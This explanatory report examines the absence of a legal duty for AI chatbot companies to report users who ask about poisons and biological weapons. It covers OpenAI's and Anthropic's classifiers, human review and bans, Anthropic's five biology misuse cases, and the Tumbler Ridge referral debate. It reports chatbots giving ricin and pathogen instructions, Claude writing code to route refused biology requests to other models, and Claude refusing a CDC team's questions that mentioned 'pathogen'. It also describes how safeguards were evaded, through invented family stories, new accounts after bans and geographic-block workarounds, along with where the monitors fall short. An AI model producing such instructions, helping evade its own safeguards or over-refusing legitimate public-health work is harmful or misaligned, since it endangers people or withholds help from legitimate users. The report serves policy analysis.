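# The absence of a legal duty to report chatbot questions about biological weapons and poisons

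## What the Journal reported and what was not passed on to the authorities

A company that runs an AI chatbot can read what its users type. When a user asks how to make a poison or a biological weapon, the company can withhold the answer, close the account or tell the police, but no US federal law requires it to tell the police. This gap drew wide attention in July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, such questions. Some of them had received usable answers, and OpenAI had closed their accounts without telling the authorities.

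A reporting duty here means a legal obligation on a company to tell an authority about something it has learned, with a penalty for failing to do so. A referral is a company's voluntary decision to pass a user's identity and conversations to the police or another authority. OpenAI makes referrals. Whether voluntary referral is enough depends a good deal on what happened in the cases the Journal described, and accounts of those cases differ.

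### The findings of 25 July 2026

The Journal published its investigation on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Pearl (2026) wrote in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, for the technology site Gizmodo, that the Journal's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They described hundreds of users around the world whom OpenAI had detected, or otherwise knew to be, asking for biological weapons instructions. The figure therefore excludes anyone OpenAI did not notice.

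OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. The typical case is therefore less alarming than the word "bioweapons" suggests, since a poisoner usually targets one person or household. Some of the other queries were more alarming. CybersecAsia mentions users who asked about making pathogens airborne and about measles variants that would resist vaccines. It also mentions ricin, a toxin banned by international treaties.

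Employees described the answers as patient and simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", in the Journal's phrase as Pearl quotes it. The Journal learned of the experts' conclusions from unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The experts were assessing text, and someone with a correct recipe would still have to get the materials and do the work. Pearl thought reliable books were probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

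The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally flagged its model GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. According to the article, the company lowered the rating that fall, although employees kept finding problematic responses. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

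### Where the accounts differ

Pearl dates the queries to "last summer", meaning the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have been arriving "since last summer". 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, also describes an open-ended period, starting with an upgrade of ChatGPT that summer. Pearl's wording would mean that a burst of queries ended long before the Journal wrote about it, but on the other wording the queries may still have been arriving. A second South Korean article, 김 (2026), *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, supports the longer period by dating one of the exchanges to early 2026.

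The reports also differ in what they count. Most outlets write of hundreds of users, but a Korean outlet writes of hundreds of inquiries. One person can send dozens of inquiries, so if the Korean wording is right, OpenAI had fewer people to report than the headlines implied.

The accounts also disagree on how often ChatGPT complied. CybersecAsia could give the impression that it answered everyone. The Decoder writes that "some" users got step-by-step guides. 이, the most careful of the accounts, notes that users did not all receive the same level of detail and that the number of cases is not public. *AI WARNING*, a short item in The Yeshiva World, a small New York outlet, reports that the systems blocked many of the requests. The safest reading is that ChatGPT refused an unknown share of the queries and answered others in varying depth.

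The sources agree more on the central point of whether OpenAI told anyone. Pearl, CybersecAsia, 이 and The Decoder all report that it did not notify the authorities. Only The Yeshiva World softens this, writing that OpenAI "did not always report" the users, which would mean that it had reported some of them. That version deserves less weight because the same item describes the queries as attempts by researchers and users to test the models, whereas Pearl took the Journal to be strongly implying ordinary use by real customers.

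Accounts differ on when the user who asked about ricin mentioned killing their parents, which bears directly on what a reporting duty would have caught. According to 김, the user said in the request that the poison was for killing their parents, and ChatGPT explained in detail how to make it. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), from Norway, reports that ChatGPT gave the instructions before the user expressed a wish to kill their parents. If the threat came first, ChatGPT gave instructions to someone who had just stated a plan to commit murder. Otherwise, its mistake was to answer a question about ricin at all, and OpenAI could have learned of the threat only after the instructions had been given.

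Either way, OpenAI's records contained a statement of intent to kill two people whom the police could probably have identified from the account holder's name. OpenAI did not report this statement if The Decoder is right that it reported none of the incidents.

### OpenAI's reply, and what it leaves unexplained

Pearl reports that OpenAI told the Journal it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. OpenAI also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates the models before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to extract dangerous biological information. Pearl adds that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against tricks that some users had used, such as presenting the request as part of an invented family story.

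OpenAI's reply depends heavily on the word "credible". A credible threat roughly means signs that a particular person intends real harm and could carry it out, though companies and laws define it differently. OpenAI's staff may have assessed each of these users against the company's test and found that none met it. Or they may have treated the matter as a breach of the terms of use, closed the accounts, and never considered case by case whether other people were in danger. The statement is consistent with either, and the published information does not show which happened.

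If OpenAI did assess every user, a law with the same threshold would only have let a regulator or a court check the company's judgment afterwards. If it did not, even a modest law would have forced it to make the assessments it never made. The ricin case makes it harder to believe that OpenAI assessed every user, since the user had named both a poison and the intended victims. It is still possible, because reviewers may have had reasons to think the user was joking or probing the system, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not give the Journal.

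Nobody has confirmed the users' intent either. They may have been preparing crimes or testing how the chatbot would respond. Banning a user doesn't settle the question, because it ends the conversation in which the user might have revealed more, and the user can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot. Only someone with the power to make inquiries outside the chat could find out, and OpenAI did not give the users' names to anyone with that power.

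OpenAI's later figures do little to show whether it has ever referred a comparable case. On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown of the number, so it is impossible to tell whether any of those referrals concerned a poison or a pathogen. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of an earlier Journal article, put the usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year. Two hundred in a quarter is more than 25 times that rate, if the two figures count the same thing.

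OpenAI has promised a fuller account in early 2027, in the first of a series of half-yearly safety reports. According to Bot Mutiny, that first report will cover the second half of 2026. Most of the cases the Journal described happened earlier, so the report may well leave them out.

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has published more about its own cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. Anthropic writes that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This shows some willingness to pass information on, but it is not evidence that Anthropic gave the police the name of any user who had asked about biology. The wording would also cover sharing information with an industry partner,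 or describing a method without naming anyone.

### A question, a threat and a failure of the model

A law might require a company to report a user's question, a user's threat, or a failure of the model, and each report would give different information to a different authority. Much of the coverage combined several complaints. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* (2026), for example, linked the chatbots' answers to the lack of mandatory alerts, as though an alert would have fixed the answers.

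A duty to report questions would require a company to identify to the police anyone who asked how to make a poison or a weapon, whatever the reason. It would have covered all the hundreds of users in the Journal's account. It would also cover crime novelists, worried parents and students, none of whom has done anything except ask. The police, rather than the company, would have to judge each person's intentions.

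A threat is a statement or other sign that the user means to hurt someone. It is equally serious if the chatbot refuses to answer, or if it is made in an email. On the published accounts, a duty to report only threats would have covered the ricin user and perhaps very few others. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican member of Congress, introduced a bill of this kind in May 2026. According to Digi.no, it would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats to the government.

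ChatGPT gave out instructions that OpenAI had designed it to withhold, which is a failure of the product whatever the users intended. A developer can describe such a failure to a government body in an incident report, a report about a dangerous event or capability of its model, without naming any users. The report best suits a regulator, who can ask for a repair, and would be of little use to a detective. CybersecAsia cites the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026 that would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-drafted explanations. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* likewise classes the matter as an incident because of what the chatbots produced.

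A company could therefore comply fully with one such law and still leave the gap that troubled the Journal's readers. Under a duty to report model failures, OpenAI might have had to tell a federal agency that ChatGPT was explaining how to make ricin, without mentioning the user who wanted to kill their parents. It would have had to name that user under a duty to report threats, but the government would not have learned about the other answers.

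### Three test conversations

Three invented conversations, none of which describes a real user, help show what a given rule would do. In each, the chatbot may refuse or answer. If it refuses, the model has not failed, but the case is otherwise the same.

In conversation A, a user asks how to make a poison, rewords the request repeatedly over several days, and never gives a purpose. Judging by the published accounts, most of the people in the Journal's investigation behaved roughly like this. Persistence is the only sign of anything worse than curiosity, and it is a weak one, because someone who is only testing the chatbot's limits will also persist.

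In conversation B, a user makes the same request, then names the intended victim and the day they plan to use the poison. The ricin case is similar, but the accounts of it mention no date. B is meant to be the easy case. A rule that does not get B reported to the police will get almost nothing reported, and if a company may lawfully keep B to itself, the law leaves reporting entirely to the company.

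In conversation C, a user who claims to be a virologist asks a dual-use question, one whose answer serves both legitimate science and weapons work. The user mentions no victim and no wish to harm anyone, and the company cannot quickly verify the user's job. Anthropic faced this difficulty in 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company disrupted work by several scientists who were using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that users do not announce their plans like villains in a comic book. The company could not determine whether the scientists' purpose was legitimate, and it erred on the side of caution.

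C is also hard because a real virologist is both the user who could do the most damage with a full answer and the one with the best reason to ask. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that studies large-scale risks from AI, reportedly worries about chatbots helping people who already know some biology, and about terrorist organisations whose trained staff could use a chatbot to work out why an experiment failed. But too much suspicion can obstruct legitimate work. Earlier in 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using Claude to help trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, and according to Digi.no the model refused to answer questions that contained the word "pathogen".

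## How companies detect and review dangerous biology questions

A company can refer a user to the police only if it has noticed them. Before anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic considers doing so, the conversation has usually gone through the model and some automated monitoring, and may have gone to a human reviewer who can have the account closed. Some information is lost in this process, so a company can be certain that a user broke its rules but know very little about who the user is or what they meant to do.

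OpenAI outlined its process in June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the first model it treated that way was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. The system card for OpenAI's next major model, *GPT-5*, put the reasoning version in the same category. (A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities and safeguards.) Early versions of the safeguards were therefore already running when the users in the Journal's investigation asked their questions.

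### Refusal

The model itself is the first filter, since it can answer a question fully, answer it partially or refuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests. For dual-use questions in fields such as virology or genetic engineering, it trains them to explain the science in general terms and to leave out step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. Such an answer can still be useful to an expert but should not give a novice enough to act on.

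A refusal keeps the information from the user, but no employee learns of it unless another system flags the conversation. A novelist and a poisoner who type the same question get much the same reply, so the refusal doesn't help tell them apart. A user who is refused outright at the first question may also leave before writing anything that would show why they asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use questions from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This limits what those users can learn from ChatGPT, but it does not by itself alert anyone outside the company.

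The same document gives a reason for the extra caution. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model before release and recorded its highest score yet on a test of virology knowledge. The model correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse. On two other biology tests, it did no better than its predecessor. Still, wrongly answering a dangerous question now reveals more than it did in 2025.

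### Classifiers

Refusals sometimes fail, as they did for some of the Journal's users, so OpenAI also runs classifiers, automated systems that score conversations and flag those that look dangerous. According to the June 2025 outline, monitors cover every product that uses the company's most advanced models. If the filters flag a response as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and a person reviews the case "when needed".

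By July 2026 the system had more parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, all of which the company treated as High in biology. The two more capable ones, Sol and Terra, came with a new kind of classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it is composing an answer and can interrupt it partway. Other systems scan the text of some conversations and block unsafe output as it appears. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says this scan has two stages: a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model judges whether the response breaks OpenAI's policy. NeuralTrust writes that the monitor covers every conversation, whereas OpenAI writes of "certain conversations". Both can be right if the fast classifier reads every conversation and passes only some to the slower model.

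These systems exist mainly to stop dangerous information from reaching users, rather than to find dangerous users. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, says that the monitoring system for ChatGPT agent flags conversations about biology and then checks whether the *responses* are harmful enough to block. If the model has refused properly, the check has nothing to block, even though the user may be just as dangerous as one who got an answer.

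OpenAI also looks at the request and the account. According to an OpenAI help page, the content of a request or response can trigger extra checks, as can a high volume of recent requests that its automated systems identified as potentially risky. After a series of risky biology requests, the checks may temporarily apply to all of the account's requests to Sol or Terra, on any subject, and can carry over from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Separate systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. A company that keeps this kind of record has the beginnings of a case file on a persistent user, but the record may not show why the user made the requests.

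The system also reflects OpenAI's assumption, stated in the GPT-5.6 card, that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help across many steps. OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to slow such a person down, so it is less worried about one bad answer getting past one layer of defense. That is reasonable for a pathogen weapon, which takes long and difficult laboratory work. It fits a household poisoning much less well, because a poisoner might need only one answer, and most of the queries in the Journal's account concerned poisons. The system can therefore work as intended and still be poorly suited to spotting the users police would most want to hear about.

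### Human review

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI said it needs "near perfection", and added that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly identify harmful uses that escape automated detection. This is difficult because, in the process OpenAI outlined that same month, human reviewers mostly see cases that the automated system sends them. A conversation that no classifier flags will normally have no human reader, so reviewers can correct false alarms much more easily than missed cases.

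Companies have other ways to find a missed case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources, along with the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. According to NTI, OpenAI watches social media for newly discovered weaknesses in its safeguards. These methods tend to find organized groups or widely shared tricks, and are unlikely to find one person asking about one poison.

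Reading more conversations is not a realistic remedy because there are too many users. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the company's users at more than 900 million a week. If its classifiers wrongly flagged only one user in every 100,000 each week, reviewers would have 9,000 innocent people to consider every week, on top of anyone who deserved the attention. That error rate is hypothetical. OpenAI's outline does not give the real rate, the number of conversations the filters flag, or the number of those that a person reads.

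According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, when a flagged conversation or account reaches a person, trained staff assess it in context, with limited access to user information and under confidentiality rules. This is the first point at which someone can notice that a user has asked about a toxin alongside a complaint about a relative. However, reviewers with the right expertise may be scarce. When OpenAI recruited people to attack its safeguards, it found that most specialists in breaking AI systems could not judge whether a biological answer was harmful, and most biologists had no experience of breaking AI systems. Reviewing flagged conversations requires some of the same combination of skills, because the reviewer has to understand both the science and what the user was trying to get the model to do.

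Reviewers mainly decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules. The company may then suspend the account or investigate the user further, and it says that "in egregious cases" it may notify law enforcement. The outline does not define "egregious". A reviewer can tell from the text alone whether the user broke the rules, but usually needs other facts to judge whether anyone is in danger.

### Suspension and return

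Suspending an account after a reviewer's finding cuts off a user who has no other access and delays a persistent one, which is what OpenAI's threat model requires of a suspension. But after the suspension, the company can no longer monitor that user.

How long a ban keeps someone out depends on the user. A frightened or merely curious person may never come back, but a determined and well-organized one can return quickly. In 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to one operation, and the operator had access again within days. Within weeks, the operator was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic recognized the returning operation only because investigators had already studied it closely. A single user who opens a new account and words the question differently gives investigators far less to recognize, and the company may treat them as a new user.

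### Anthropic's five biology cases

That operation was the first of five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report, published on 10 September 2026, which follows real cases through the whole process. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that they intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to change the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, and it can help in designing vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had already stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff looked further because the application described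 civilian researchers while placing the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

After a block and an investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and reported its findings to the affected AI companies and government authorities. These measures did not keep the researchers away from Claude for long. The operator returned, as described above, and set up the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya work also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

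In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages on a study of highly pathogenic bird flu. The researcher planned to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread in animals. Anthropic says it "discovered" this user in May 2026 but does not explain how. Its classifiers had kept the work off its stronger models, and it judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. By that assessment the safeguards limited the damage, but the researcher still pursued a plan of very high concern for weeks before the account was closed.

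The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. A single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The stated aim was to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system and to confirm that removing one weakens the virus. The classifier did not block this work. The published clues to this case concern the account more than the biology. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure shared with a group of already banned accounts.

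The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them. The declared goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company banned these users in May 2026, saying they were using Claude from places where it is not available.

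The chikungunya case is the only one in which Anthropic specifically states that it informed government authorities. For the other four, it gives only a general assurance that it shared intelligence "where appropriate", so it is unclear whether any authority heard about the bird flu researcher. Even in the chikungunya case, the report does not name the authorities or state whether they received any scientist's name.

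Much of the coverage overstated how well the safeguards worked. The physician Gounder (2026) wrote in the subtitle of her essay *Anthropic report*, published the same day, that Anthropic had "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". The classifier blocked the initial requests in one case, confined the work to weaker models in another, and let most or all of the work through in the other three. Anthropic closed accounts in all five cases, but often after the users had received their answers. Gounder was right that Anthropic acted voluntarily, since no US law required it to build the classifier or publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for doing both and complained about the lack of any requirement. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, made the same complaint, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the country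 is "counting on AI corporations" to block weapons of mass destruction.

Experts disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed it in advance, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking such help. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that the pathogens in question are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. He accepted that hidden access could be a sign of secrecy but said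 it could equally come from scientists who wanted the best available tools. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a geographic block.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber's description requires knowing the researchers' purpose, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company does not know whether even the chikungunya work was meant for a weapon. The cases may still be dangerous, but a careful company with trained investigators and months to work could not determine the researchers' purpose, which is the first thing a police officer would ask about.

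The orthopoxvirus case shows how easily a summary can affect how dangerous a request seems. Gounder describes that application as a plan to alter the viruses so that they could "better dodge immune defenses". Anthropic says the researcher proposed to remove an immune-evasion gene and confirm that the virus became weaker. Anthropic adds that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus, so Gounder's concern has a basis, but her sentence describes a different experiment. If a police officer received only a short summary of a conversation, the officer's judgment would depend heavily on which of those descriptions the company had written.

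### What a company cannot see

When Gounder asked how to tell whether research belongs to a weapons program, Koblentz listed the researcher's publications, the institution and its ties, the funding sources, and evidence that the country has an active program. Little of that appears in a chat. The company has the text, any uploaded files, and account details such as an email address and the network the user connected from. The account details can be false, and one account may not correspond to one person, as the orthopoxvirus case showed.

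Equipment and materials are even harder for a developer to see. OpenAI wrote in its biodefense plan that "biology is physical" and depends on laboratories and materials. The company was discussing defensive research, but the point applies equally to an attack. A user can invent a laboratory or leave out a real one. Idle questions often turn into real preparation when someone buys or collects something, and the chatbot's developer has no part in that step.

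The text of a chat sometimes reveals what a user has or is doing in the physical world. In the bird flu case, the researcher gave Claude genetic sequencing output whose labels suggested that the group probably had the virus. In the venom case, information that the researcher shared with Claude revealed the link to a state program. Professionals who use a chatbot for daily work disclose a good deal about that work, while an amateur with no data to analyze discloses much less and so could be harder to assess.

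Both companies now want to know more about users in advance. Anthropic concluded from the five cases that a classifier cannot reliably recognize intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programs that verify users first. It also wants to retain enough data for investigators to identify misuse. OpenAI is expanding a similar trusted-access system for vetted institutions. Such programs would help with professional scientists, whose employers can vouch for them, but companies would still not know why an ordinary account holder asks about poison.

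### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic wrote in its September report that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI had published no such cases by then. Anthropic has an interest in having been first, and its claim covers only published cases. A developer may monitor biology questions closely, ban users and inform governments without publishing anything about it.

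A company that publishes threat reports may still disclose nothing about biology. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for covert propaganda. It traces their methods in detail but contains no biology cases, although OpenAI had by then received the queries that the Journal reported a month later.

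The lack of comparable cases makes companies' monitoring hard to assess. The chikungunya platform sent another company's model requests that Claude would refuse, and as Gounder points out, Anthropic did not reveal which model it was or whether it answered. Anthropic informed the affected companies, but its report does not cover what they did with the information, so nobody outside can tell whether the second company's monitoring caught what Anthropic's had already stopped.

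### Conversations A, B and C

In Conversation A, a user rewords a request for a poison over several days without giving a purpose. OpenAI's systems would very probably flag it, because the subject should trigger a first check and the repetition is the kind of pattern that leads to checks on the whole account. Anthropic is less certain to flag it, because its biology classifier targets weapons with catastrophic potential and might not cover a common poison. In that case, another monitor would have to detect the conversation. If a reviewer did read it, the company would probably ban the user without knowing the purpose of the request.

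Conversation B should be the easiest to flag because the user names a victim and a date, but a biology classifier would help little. The answer to the poison question is equally dangerous whether or not the user has named anyone, so a system that scores the danger of the answer would rate B about the same as A. Telling them apart requires monitoring for violence or a human reader. OpenAI has both, and its GPT-6 Astra tests include violent conversations in which the intent becomes clear only from the wider context, which is harder to detect than the intent in B. But if the company closed the account after the user asked about poison and before the user named the victim, its records would contain only a conversation like A.

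For C, the self-described virologist with a dual-use question, the outcome depends on the subject. OpenAI's models should give a general answer and withhold the laboratory detail, perhaps with an additional check. Anthropic would block and possibly investigate a request like the chikungunya application, while one like the venom project could continue largely undisturbed. Anthropic banned the venom researcher because of the researcher's location, so a virologist doing similar work from a country where Claude is available might never have come to the company's attention.

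## How companies decide whether to tell the police

Closing a user's account and telling the police about the user are separate decisions. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen "directly between OpenAI and the user". In those cases OpenAI tells the user that they have broken its rules but does not tell anyone else.

According to the same post, the person who reviews a flagged conversation can dismiss it, act against the account or pass the case up. The small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more thorough investigation, in which staff rate the risk against "structured criteria" that the post does not list. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" that a user will hurt someone else.

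### What the test asks

Four signs matter most to a test like this. Intent distinguishes a plan from a fantasy, a novel or a question about the news. A target gives the police someone to protect. Means, such as a gun or a way to get one, show whether the person could carry out the threat. Timing helps show whether the harm is close enough to meet the requirement of imminence. A threat can be credible without being imminent, as when someone who owns a rifle writes about killing a named colleague "one day."

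When a case falls short of the test, OpenAI can still ban the user, but it has described few steps between a ban and a call to the police. It has added one for teenagers. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Unlike a reviewer, a parent can talk to the child or lock up a gun. The alert doesn't reach families without linked accounts, and it does nothing about adults who live alone.

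### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's test drew public attention because of a user who did not meet it. In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the rural town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), an automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of them saw a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

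OpenAI closed the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT, and the company's system for detecting banned users who return did not detect her.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself. According to the police, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) puts the number of injured at around two dozen. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. It found her second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about that account too.

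The Wall Street Journal reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The newspaper does not date the visits. If they came before June 2025, OpenAI's staff judged how dangerous she was without knowing about the guns, and a referral would have given the chats to officers who did. But the police had already dealt directly with a troubled young person in a home with guns, and the killings still happened, so it is far from certain that a report about her chats would have prevented them.

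It is also unclear whether OpenAI misapplied its rule or had a rule that was too narrow. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not amount to a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent *planning*". Planning is a harder standard to meet, because a person can be dangerous without describing a plan to a chatbot. If reviewers were looking for planning, several days of violent scenarios with no place or date could have fallen short of that standard, even if they alarmed the reviewers.

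The chats would help settle this. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the public release of OpenAI's records of them in the lawsuits over the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company is contesting a separate order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

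### The reaction in Canada

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in the last week of February. Osman (2026) writes in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that Solomon found the company's protocols lacking, and that ministers threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve them. The company's letter came two days after the meeting.

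David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the promised changes "cold comfort". His main objection was that companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no apparent consequences when they fail to meet them. Taylor Owen of McGill University, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, thought it wrong for ministers to use the threat of regulation to get a company to regulate itself.

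Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. According to Fortune (2026), Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change described in O'Leary's letter of 26 February is that OpenAI made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. The letter says that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

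OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and a periodic review of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The direct contacts are useful because an American company that decides to report someone in a small Canadian town has to find an officer who will read the report and act on it, and sending it to a general inbox could delay action by days.

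The letter does not make clear whether the looser criteria were in force before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", so the work would at least have started by then. If the new criteria already applied, the company had on file an account that met them, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone rechecked it. The letter also doesn't promise a review of other old bans, so people who were not reported under the old criteria could remain unreported even if they meet the new ones.

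The new criteria still require imminence. The April post repeats the phrase "imminent and credible" and allows flexibility only in how reviewers infer the risk. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the case that prompted the change, because the attack came about eight months after the flag. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the evidence now available does not show that an attack was imminent in June 2025, and OpenAI may have been right on that narrow point. By saying it would now refer the account, the company either counts an attack many months away as imminent or accepts that it will sometimes refer people who are not about to act. I suspect the second is closer to how reviewers work in practice, since they can't know the date of an attack that the user hasn't mentioned.

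A school attack in Finland in May 2025 followed a similarly long period of preparation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan before stabbing three classmates. Someone who read those chats in the first month might have found a detailed plan but no sign that the attack was near. A reviewer who applied the imminence requirement strictly would not have contacted the police at that stage, when they would have had the most time to act.

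OpenAI revised its safeguards again on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and Constantin writes that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. The coverage of the announcement mentions no new threshold for referring users to the police. Ending a chat early, like an early ban, can stop a user before they write something that would have met the existing threshold.

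### Who makes the decision

Accounts differ on who made the June 2025 decision. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's leaders made it over the objections of some staff. Fortune, summarizing the Journal, gives the impression that the group of a dozen employees debated the matter and made the decision themselves.

The lawsuits filed in September go much further. Bond reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The complaints say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. The plaintiffs make part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

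Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that they set and apply the standards for referral, and that public relations plays no role. But in the statements that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the final decision or whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, a team whose job is to judge threats thought this case met the standards, and the problem lay with their superiors. If they were divided, as the Journal's account suggests, the standards were too vague for trained people to agree on.

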